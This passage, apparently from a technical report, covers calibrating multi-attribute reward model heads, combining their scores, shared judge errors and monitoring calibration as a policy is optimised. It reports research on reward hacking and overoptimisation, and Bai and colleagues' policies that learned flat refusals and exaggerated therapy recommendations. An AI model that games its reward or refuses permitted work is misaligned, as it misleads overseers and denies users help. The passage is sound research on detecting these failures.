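Other ways of combining scores can fail even when the scores are jointly calibrated. Suppose that, for a group of responses with identical scores, the heads correctly predict that 75 percent will be judged correct and 75 percent harmless. The product is 0.56, but the share judged both correct and harmless could be as high as 0.75, if the same responses fail on both attributes, or as low as 0.50, if no response fails on both. The product is right only when the two judgements are independent within the group. The sum of log-probabilities depends on the same assumption.

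A total that takes the minimum of calibrated attribute scores is, on average, either right or too high. Suppose raters give half of a group of responses 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and give the other half 2 and 4. Both heads should predict 3, so the minimum of the predictions is 3, but every response has a true minimum of 2. In general, the minimum of the averages is never below the average of the minimums.

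When a score has to meet a threshold, the spread of the ratings matters even for one attribute. A correct prediction of 3.2 could describe a group in which 80 percent of ratings are 3 and the rest are 4, or one in which 80 percent are 4 and the rest are 0. If the requirement is a rating of at least 3, all the ratings in the first group meet it, but 20 percent of those in the second do not.

A developer might therefore add a head that predicts the variance of the ratings. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a head can fail a calibration check even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose there are two equally large groups of responses, and every rating is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The variance within each group is zero, so a perfect head predicts zero for both. A calibration check pools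 all the responses with a predicted variance of zero, but the pooled ratings have a variance of 0.25. Grouping responses by both predicted mean and predicted variance removes this mismatch.

Margins cause a similar problem for heads trained on choices. The proof covers sums of preference probabilities, but developers usually add margins, which are log-odds. If raters prefer A at a rate of 0.6 in half of the pairs and 0.9 in the other half, a calibrated head that cannot tell the halves apart predicts 0.75, which is a margin of 1.10, while the true log-odds average 1.30. A sum of margins therefore needs its own check against people's choices, even if each head is calibrated.

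For products, minimums and thresholds, the direct fix is to collect labels for the combined condition, for example by asking raters whether a response is both correct and harmless.

### The same gap in rankings

Thies and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities for complete rankings of several responses are calibrated, then so are the probabilities it implies for any subset of the responses and for the top few places. Like the proof for weighted sums, theirs groups cases by the full prediction and then averages. Calibration on subsets or on the top few places doesn't guarantee calibration on complete rankings.

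In one counterexample, all six rankings of three items are equally likely, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly gives each item in any pair a 1/2 chance of ranking above the other. But it gives item 2 only a 1/6 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/3. The model would therefore pass every pairwise check and still mislead someone choosing the best of three responses.

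Conversely, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer rankings, can predict every pair correctly and still give the wrong chance that a response is best. If the predictions and the truth in the example are swapped, a reward model gives all three responses the same score. It predicts every pair correctly but gives response 2 a 1/3 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/6. This would happen if raters were split between responses 1 and 3 and most of them ranked response 2 second as a compromise.

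In experiments by Thies and colleagues on two real-world ranking datasets, the method with the best pairwise calibration trained a separate classifier for each pair of items. But when they converted the classifiers' probabilities into one Plackett–Luce score per item, the result was poorly calibrated.

These theorems concern the order of several items on one scale rather than several attributes of one response. In both settings, calibrated parts can give a miscalibrated whole because a check on one part pools cases that differ in the rest of the prediction, and the errors in those cases can cancel.

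### Calibration within subgroups

One way to prevent this cancellation is to require calibration within each subgroup. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this requirement, which they called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* out of concern for fairness. A lender's model could give every member of a community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would still refuse members who were well able to repay.

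For a collection of groups, which may overlap, a predictor is multicalibrated to within α if, in every group and at every predicted value v,

$$\big|\, v - E[Y \mid \text{group},\ \text{prediction} = v] \,\big| \le \alpha$$

apart from a small allowance for values that few members receive. The groups can depend on anything a program can compute from the input. For a reward model, they can therefore include "responses with a clarity score of 0.75".

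Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the average is wrong, corrects the predictions there, and repeats until it finds no more such cases. In the two-attribute example, it would lower correctness scores of 0.75 to 0.65 among responses with high clarity scores and raise them to 0.85 among those with low clarity scores. Doing the same for clarity gives the correct totals of 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.5.

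This correction also separates responses with the same correctness score, which no map from that score alone can do. It lowers the mean squared error of the correctness head by 0.005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that multicalibration loses little accuracy. The best multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error at most 6α above that of the best predictor in any chosen set. Where the correction changes predictions a lot, those predictions become more accurate.

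Multicalibration can need many more labels than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error by the ECE in the worst group. To guarantee an error of at most ε, ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² labels, so halving the error takes four times as many. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes eight times as many. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, needed about 1/ε⁷. Later methods reduced this to 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

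With a fixed number of groups, the number of labels needed again grows as 1/ε², but it can also grow in proportion to the number of distinct combinations of groups. The simple method that achieves this predicts the average for each combination, so it ignores any finer differences between the responses in it.

Calibrating several attributes jointly is harder still. Lu and colleagues report that multicalibrating d averages together to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε^(d+2) labelled cases, a result they credit to Collina and colleagues. For five attributes the exponent is 7, so halving the error takes 128 times as many cases. These rates are for the hardest possible problems, and real heads may need far less data. But even splitting each of five attributes into just a high and a low band gives 32 combinations, and 200 responses in each means 6,400 responses and 32,000 attribute labels. With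 five bands per attribute there are 3,125 combinations, which would need 625,000 responses.

A developer can save most of this by fitting a formula with a few terms instead of a separate correction for every combination of scores. For the two-attribute example, a regression of the correctness judgements on both scores and their product fits all four rates exactly. With five attributes, it makes sense to start by adding products for the pairs most likely to share errors.

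### Errors that heads share

Adding scores averages out some of their errors, but not the ones they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study this for panels of AI judges and reward models. They write judge j's score for a response as

$$\text{score}_j = \text{quality} + \text{offset}_j + e_j$$

where the offset is the same for every response to a prompt and the error e_j varies from response to response. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

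$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of one judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.55, the variance falls only to about two-thirds, as it would with 1.5 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab measured roughly this for a panel of four reward models from three model families, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

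In a second test, reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a small language model that got 3 percent right. Averaging five reward models picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models did on average. None of the five alternatives to the plain average, including one that set the weights from the covariance of the errors, was reliably better or worse. Because so few answers were correct, the test could have missed modest differences.

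Every judge in that work scores the same quality, so the figure of 1.5 does not carry over to attribute heads. The role of covariance does, and it determines whether a sum of separately calibrated attributes is too extreme. Suppose that two attributes' true values vary with variance 1 and correlation r. Each raw score is the true value plus an unrelated error of variance v, the two errors have correlation ρ, and everything follows a bell curve. Measured from the average, each score becomes calibrated on its own when divided by 1 + v. The slope of the true total against the predicted total is then

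$$\frac{(1 + r)(1 + v)}{1 + r + v(1 + \rho)}$$

The slope is 1 only if the errors are as strongly correlated as the true values (ρ = r). If the errors are more strongly correlated, the total is overconfident. For example, if the true values are uncorrelated, the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and v = 1, the slope is 0.8. When the predicted total is 2 points above average, the true total is then on average 1.6 points above. If the true values are more strongly correlated than the errors, the slope is above 1 and the total is underconfident.

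In *HelpSteer2*, verbosity ratings are almost unrelated to helpfulness ratings, so even a modest error shared by the verbosity and helpfulness heads would make their sum overconfident. Correctness ratings are strongly correlated with helpfulness ratings, probably more strongly than the two heads' errors are, so the sum of the correctness and helpfulness heads is more likely to be underconfident.

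The developer cannot measure shared errors from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any quantity to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Agreement among judges is therefore not evidence that they have no shared error.

Human labels solve this problem, but noise in the labels can look like an error shared by the heads. If one person rates both the correctness and the clarity of a response and is in a generous mood, both heads will appear to have scored it too low. Afrin and Shihab show that measuring all errors against the same noisy standard adds the variance of its noise to every covariance between them, and that using two standards with independent errors removes this effect. This is another reason to have different people rate each attribute.

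They also warn that converting scores to ranks does not justify adding them. Ranks, like quantiles, discard the size of the differences between scores. They advise fitting each judge's scores to a common target on held-out data, for example by isotonic regression.

### Attributes whose importance depends on context

A total can match the weighted sum of attribute ratings perfectly and still disagree with people's overall judgements if an attribute matters more in some situations than in others. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) addresses this problem for robots. A robot arm's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. The tilt of a cup matters more when the cup is full. In both cases, the person's concern for safety stays the same.

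One method keeps the total as a weighted sum but first passes each feature through a learned function of the feature and the whole situation. For example, when a stove is off, the function should give every distance from it the same value. The output is called a "calibrated feature", though it has little to do with calibration as defined here. These features lie between 0 and 1 and enter the Bradley-Terry formula directly, so no predicted probability can exceed about 0.73, even where people agree completely.

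People train the functions by comparing two situations and saying in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that the two are equal. The weights are then learned from ordinary preferences between situations. In tests with simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, which is the structure the method assumes. In a study with 12 people, participants could answer the questions and teach the robot their own preferences.

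In a reward model, the equivalent of a context-adjusted feature is a head that scores whether the amount of detail suits the request, replacing one that scores verbosity. The new head's score can depend on the prompt and the rest of the response, so extra detail need not raise the score of a wrong answer. The developer has to collect new labels for this head, because verbosity ratings don't measure whether the detail suits the request.

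### Testing the total

A direct test needs ratings of each attribute and, for the same held-out responses, overall judgements from people who did not rate the attributes.

The developer first plots the weighted sum of the attribute ratings against the total. Both are in the same units, so the curve should lie on the diagonal without any fitting. In the two-attribute example, the curve would be at 1.3 where the diagonal is at 1.5, so the developer would know that the heads are not jointly calibrated for those weights.

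The developer next plots overall judgements against the total. Their units usually differ, so the developer first fits a straight line, or a temperature if the labels are choices, to part of the data and then draws the curve on the rest. If the sum of the attribute ratings matched the total but this curve bends, the problem is the weights, the decision to add the attributes at all, or an attribute whose importance changes with context. A straight curve can still hide errors that differ between kinds of prompt, so a separate curve for each major kind is useful.

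To locate a fault in the heads, the developer splits the responses into those with high and low scores on one attribute and draws another attribute's curve for each half. Suppose 200 responses in the example have a correctness score of 0.75, and half of them have high clarity scores. With one yes-or-no judgement per response, the observed rates in the two halves would be about 0.65 and 0.85. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.06, so the same 200 labels that made the head appear calibrated are enough to reveal the fault. For heads trained on choices, the equivalent split is between pairs where both heads score the same response higher and pairs where they score different responses higher.

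Five attributes give 20 such splits, and one may stand out by chance, so the developer should confirm a suspicious split on fresh labels before correcting for it.

Random samples contain few responses that score high on every attribute, so the developer should find more of them in a large pool and label them. If the total is wrong for these responses and fixing the heads would take too many resources, a recalibration map fitted to the total can correct it. The map has to be refitted whenever the weights change, and it works only for responses like the ones used to fit it.

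## Whether calibration holds when the scores are optimised

A calibration curve describes responses like the ones that raters labelled. When a developer favours high scores, users see a different mix of responses. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy hasn't changed, so a calibrated score can still be right for the selected response. Training on the scores changes the policy, which starts to write new kinds of responses, and the old curve may not apply to them.

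### Why a calibrated score can survive selection

When the highest-scoring response is chosen, its raw score tends to be too high, because a response can win through an error in its favour as well as through quality. Suppose the true average ratings of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the head adds errors that are unrelated to these ratings and have the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the winner among 16 responses scores 1.25 points above the mean, but its true rating is 0.62 points above the mean.

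The raw scores in this example are too spread out, and calibrating them halves each score's distance from the mean. The winner's calibrated score is then 0.62 points above the mean on average, which matches its true rating.

The general argument needs a score that is calibrated within the prompt x. This means that among all the responses the policy might write to x, those with a score of s have an average rating of s. If the n responses have scores s₁ to sₙ and Y_i is the rating of response i, then

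$$E[Y_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_n, x] = E[Y_i \mid s_i, x] = s_i$$

The first step holds because the responses are independent draws, so knowing the other scores doesn't help predict this response's rating. The second step is the definition of calibration within the prompt. The developer picks the winner from the scores alone, so the equation applies to the winner too, and responses that win with a score of 3.6 have an average rating of 3.6.

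Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a formula that leads to the same conclusion. If F(s) is the share of the policy's responses that score below s, then best-of-n selection multiplies the frequency of responses with score s by

$$n\,F(s)^{n-1}$$

This factor depends only on the score, so selection changes how common each score is but not how good the responses with that score are.

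The argument doesn't apply to responses from another policy, or from the same policy with different instructions. It also fails if the developer repeatedly asks the policy to revise its best response and keeps the revisions that raise the score, because the revisions are not independent draws.

When a response is selected by its total score, its correctness score is right only if the heads are also jointly calibrated, because the selected response tends to score high on several attributes at once. The heads in the earlier example with two attributes were not jointly calibrated.

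### Where pooled curves and thin top bins fail

Most calibration curves pool responses to many prompts, so they test a weaker property than calibration within each prompt. Suppose a correctness head scores every response either 0.4 or 0.8, and half of the prompts are hard questions.

| | Share of responses that score 0.8 | True correctness rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 20% | 0.60 |
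| Easy questions | 80% | 0.85 |

Four-fifths of the responses that score 0.8 come from easy questions, where the true rate is 0.85, and the rest come from hard questions, where it is 0.60. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.80, so the point lies on the diagonal. If the developer picks the best of 16 responses to each prompt, the selected response scores 0.8 for 97 percent of the hard questions and practically all of the easy ones. Hard questions then supply nearly half of the selected responses that score 0.8, and the true rate among these responses falls to 0.73. With four responses per prompt, it falls to 0.76.

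It is impractical to label enough responses to check every prompt separately. A separate curve for each major kind of prompt is a reasonable compromise, especially if high scores are more common for some kinds than for others.

Selection also concentrates the winners in the part of the curve with the fewest labels. With 4 responses per prompt, 34 percent of winners come from the top tenth of scores, and with 16 responses, 81 percent do. With 100 responses, 63 percent come from the top hundredth.

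A developer who has rated 1,000 random responses has only 10 ratings in the top hundredth by score. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of those 10 has a standard error of 0.32. Suppose the head's scores are half a point too high there and correct elsewhere. This error adds 0.005 points to the ECE, too little to notice, but it overstates the rating of the winner in best-of-100 selection by 0.32 points on average.

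Calibration can be checked directly by running the selection on new prompts and having people rate the winning responses. With 200 winning responses, the standard error of the average rating is about 0.07 points, so an error of 0.32 points would be obvious.

Heads trained on choices have a similar weakness, because a margin of 1 can separate two excellent responses or two poor ones. A curve drawn from random pairs averages over both cases, while a developer who compares the winner with the runner-up sees mostly pairs of good responses. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their reward model's accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and kept falling as they raised the threshold. This drop may not reflect miscalibration, because high-scoring responses also have smaller margins between them, and a calibrated model predicts lower accuracy for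 smaller margins. A calibration curve for the high-scoring pairs alone would show whether the model is miscalibrated on them.

### What training changes

In theory, training could preserve calibration just as selection does. Training usually penalises a policy for moving away from the starting policy. The best possible policy under that penalty, like selection, reweights the responses to a prompt by their score alone, and Choi and colleagues prove that such reweighting leaves the quality of responses at each score unchanged.

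Real training departs from this ideal because developers adjust a network's parameters, which affects many responses at once. If confident answers tend to score well, training may make the policy more confident everywhere, including in answers that score badly. Responses that were once too rare to appear in any labelled sample can also become common during training.

Choi and colleagues measured one such departure. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. They used the reward model Skywork to choose the pairs and a second reward model in place of human judgement. They then reweighted 32 existing responses to each of 200 prompts according to how much training had changed each response's probability. This raised quality by 0.021 on the second model's scale.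 Reweighting the same responses by their Skywork scores, at the same distance from the starting policy, would have raised it by 0.042.

The candidates were fixed, so new kinds of responses can't explain the shortfall. Training must have shifted probability between responses for reasons other than their scores. No people rated these responses, so the size of the effect on human ratings is unknown.

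Training can also move a policy much further than selection does. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to write the response than the old one. For best-of-n selection with no tied scores it equals

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and only 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Bai and colleagues describe the divergence in their training runs as typically below 100. A policy that gets anywhere near that limit is far outside what best-of-n selection could reach, and a check on selected responses would say little about it.

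### Early evidence from helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues' experiments are old, but they show clearly how a reward score can diverge from an independent check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes to raise the first model's score and tracked the second model's score during training.

The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The first model had become overconfident about the policy's responses, and smaller reward models were less robust than larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that both reward models learned from the same pool of raters and may share errors that a comparison between them cannot reveal, so the gap probably understates the problem.

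The same project shows why each attribute needs its own check during training. One reward model scored responses to both ordinary requests and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. As training went on, the policy's scores on the harmful prompts moved into the upper tail of the comparison data, where there were few labels. Its scores on ordinary requests stayed within the range of the data.

Consistent with this pattern, many of the policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They had also asked raters to pick the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. A flat refusal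 was easy to learn and scored very well.

### A limit for each component

If scores stop being useful above some level, a developer can stop rewarding the policy for exceeding it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this for rewards with several components. Each component had a level beyond which higher scores went with worse evaluations, and these levels depended on how strongly the components were correlated. Their method treats the levels as constraints and adjusts the components' weights during training to keep each component within its useful range. Another version searches for the levels during a single training run.

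If the helpfulness and verbosity heads are correlated, so that training for helpfulness also raises the verbosity score, a limit that the developer found by training on verbosity alone may be wrong when the model is trained on both.

A developer can use a calibration curve to choose a first cap on the score without any training. If the correctness curve follows the diagonal up to 3.5 and is flat above that, responses that score 3.9 are no more correct on average than those that score 3.5, so the developer can count every score above 3.5 as 3.5. The developer can also cap scores at the highest score that has labels, since no one knows what higher scores mean. A cap removes the policy's incentive to reach untested scores, but the policy can still find poor responses that score 3.4.

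### A calibrated reward tested during training

The most direct test of whether calibration survives training is in Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could compare the reward for every response the model wrote with whether that response was correct.

Their reward is the probability that the final answer is correct. It comes from a 26-billion-parameter model with a trained output layer that assigns probabilities to the options "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers average over both orders of the options and then apply Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and left it unchanged during training.

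They ran the same reinforcement learning, with a group of eight answers to each problem, using four different rewards: the decision model, a judge, a random reward and the answer key. The random reward tests whether training alone helps, and the answer key shows what a perfect reward would achieve. The judge used the same underlying language model, prompt and recalibration procedure as the decision model, but took its probabilities from the language model's ordinary next-word predictions. They measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

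| Reward | Accuracy after 100 steps | ECE on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Judge with next-word probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Each ECE covers the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during that run. Both rewards had been through Platt scaling, so the experiment compares how well two recalibrated rewards stayed calibrated on a new policy. It does not compare a calibrated reward with an uncalibrated one. The ECE rose by about half for the decision model, from 0.048 on the answers used for fitting, and more than doubled for the judge, from 0.062 on those answers.

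Most of that increase seems to come from the change of policy and problems, not from training. The decision model's average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, with no sign of the policy learning to inflate it. The judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

The better-calibrated reward did not clearly produce a better policy, since the 95 percent interval for the 1.3-point difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1. One possible reason is that the training method subtracts the group's average reward, so scoring every answer in a group 0.1 too low has no effect on training. In addition, 57 percent of the groups contained only right answers or only wrong ones, so neither reward could separate good answers from bad in those groups.

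In a separate experiment, calibration failed on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy got right at most three times out of eight. The decision model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but the policy was right only 17 percent of the time. The decision model still ranked answers well, and the share of wrong answers that it marked correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent. The policy improved by 1.9 points on MATH500, while one trained with the answer key improved by 3.1, a difference within the margin of error.

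This looks like the pooling problem again, because the researchers fitted the recalibration on answers of mixed difficulty and then kept only the problems where the policy mostly fails. These hard problems also made up 31 percent of the full training set, on which the reward was about 0.05 too low overall. If the reward was 0.11 too high on the hard problems in that run, it must have been about 0.12 too low on the rest, and these opposite errors partly cancelled in the overall ECE of 0.074.

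The result supports only a narrow conclusion. The experiment covers one attribute, the correctness of mathematical answers, and measures it against an answer key instead of human ratings. The RL results come from one run of each kind on one small policy, and 100 steps may be too few for a policy to find a large judge's weaknesses. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model, so an independent replication would be valuable. The experiment also didn't test a total that combines correctness with coherence and verbosity, which would give a policy more ways to raise the reward.

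### Forecasting how much each attribute will gain

A developer would like to know before optimising a score how far human ratings will follow it. Choi and colleagues estimate this from responses that several people have already rated. They imagine giving each response a weight proportional to exp(tr), where r is its score, and raising t gradually from zero. If d is the KL divergence from the original mix of responses, the gain in average human rating is approximately

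$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

for small d. To compute the coefficients, let Z be the score after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and let J be a response's average human rating minus the overall mean. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,E[JZ], \qquad B = E[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,E[JZ]\,E[Z^3]$$

A measures how strongly ratings rise with the score, so it sets the initial gain. B shows whether the gain tapers off as the weights concentrate on high scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change A or B, so the method works for uncalibrated scores.

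They applied this to 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores came from three reward models that each return a single number, so the results show how optimising one overall score affects the four attributes, but don't test separate attribute heads. The table gives the coefficients for Skywork with 95 percent intervals.

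| Attribute | A | B | B if the curve were straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.32) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | −0.05 |
| Consistency | 0.27 (0.22 to 0.32) | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.05 |
| Fluency | 0.17 (0.12 to 0.23) | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.05) | −0.03 |
| Relevance | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.02) | −0.05 |

For all three reward models, every interval for A is above zero, so a little optimisation should improve all four attributes. Of the 12 intervals for B, 11 are entirely below zero, and the other, Skywork's for coherence, includes zero.

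B can be negative even when high scores are no less trustworthy than low ones. If the average rating rises linearly with the score, J can be replaced by a multiple of Z, and B becomes E[JZ]E[Z³]/3. This is negative whenever the scores have a long lower tail, as Skywork's do. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the published coefficients.

Skywork's B for relevance is close to the straight-line value, so it is not evidence that the curve bends. For consistency and fluency, B is well below the straight-line value with all three reward models, so the curves probably flatten at the top. One likely reason is that the experts' ratings for these two attributes already average about 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room for improvement.

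The correction matters even for mild optimisation. At d = 0.10, the forecast from A alone is that consistency will rise by 0.086 points under Skywork. Including B lowers the forecast to 0.066, close to the average gain of 0.067 on summaries held out from the estimate. Including B reduced the forecast error in all 12 combinations of three reward models and four attributes. In a related test that used one person's ratings as the score, a forecast based on an isotonic calibration curve was about as accurate as one that included B. A developer who already has a good curve for each attribute can therefore use those curves to make much the same forecast.

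All of this applies only close to the starting policy. Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts up to d = 0.10, and even best-of-2 selection usually exceeds that. Under the formula, consistency would peak at d = 0.47, between best-of-3 and best-of-4 selection, but Choi and colleagues warn against reading a negative B as a predicted decline. The main experiments only reweighted existing text, so they give no evidence about new responses that a trained policy might produce.

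### Monitoring each attribute during training

A calibration curve can't be measured on a policy that doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to keep checking calibration as the policy changes. The following procedure is workable for attribute heads.

1. Before training, draw each attribute's curve on the starting policy's responses and record the range of scores that has enough labels, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile.
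2. Every few hundred steps, have the current policy answer a fixed set of prompts that it doesn't train on, and score the responses.
3. For each attribute, compute the share of scores outside the recorded range.
4. Send a random sample of the responses to raters, along with extra responses from the top of each attribute's range.
5. Mix in some of the starting policy's responses without telling the raters which are which.
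6. Redraw each attribute's curve, and the curve for the total, and compare them with the originals.

Step 3 needs no human labels, so the developer can run it often. A Bradley-Terry head's scores have no fixed zero, so for such a head the developer should use the margin between the new response and the starting policy's responses to the same prompt.

Step 5 controls for changes in the raters. Bai and colleagues note that their pool of crowdworkers changed over the project. If ratings of the old responses fall by 0.2 points, we can't infer anything about the head's calibration from a similar fall for the new ones.

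In an invented run, the results for correctness might look like this, with 100 randomly chosen responses rated each time.

| | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Average human rating | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Share of scores above the recorded range | 1% | 6% | 30% |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, each average rating has a standard error of 0.10. The gap at step 500 could therefore be chance, but the gap of 0.5 at step 1,000 is too large to be. The share of scores above the range had already risen sixfold by step 500, which is reason enough to collect more labels before continuing.

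A consistently low share of out-of-range scores is weaker evidence, because a policy can learn a new style that scores 3.3 but should score 2.8. Every score would still be in range, and only fresh labels would reveal the error. A second reward model trained on separate data, like Bai and colleagues', is an easy additional check between rounds of labelling. A growing gap between the two models' scores is a reason to pause optimisation and investigate.

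With five attributes and ten checkpoints, two or three shifts would look significant by chance, so the developer should confirm a shift on another 100 labels before interrupting the run.

If a confirmed shift has moved or tilted the whole curve, refitting the recalibration map may be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about 100 labelled answers to do this for their hard problems, but they haven't tested it. Their map from mathematics fitted programming answers badly, and refitting it with 100 labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, which is still a sizeable error.

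If the curve has flattened or turned down at the top, no increasing map can restore the lost ranking. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint, cap the attribute's score, or retrain the head on the new responses. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly every week, using comparisons between responses from their latest policies. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies with equal amounts of comparison data. They trained the first policy's reward model only on the original responses, and the second's on an even mix of original responses, selected responses and responses from newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.
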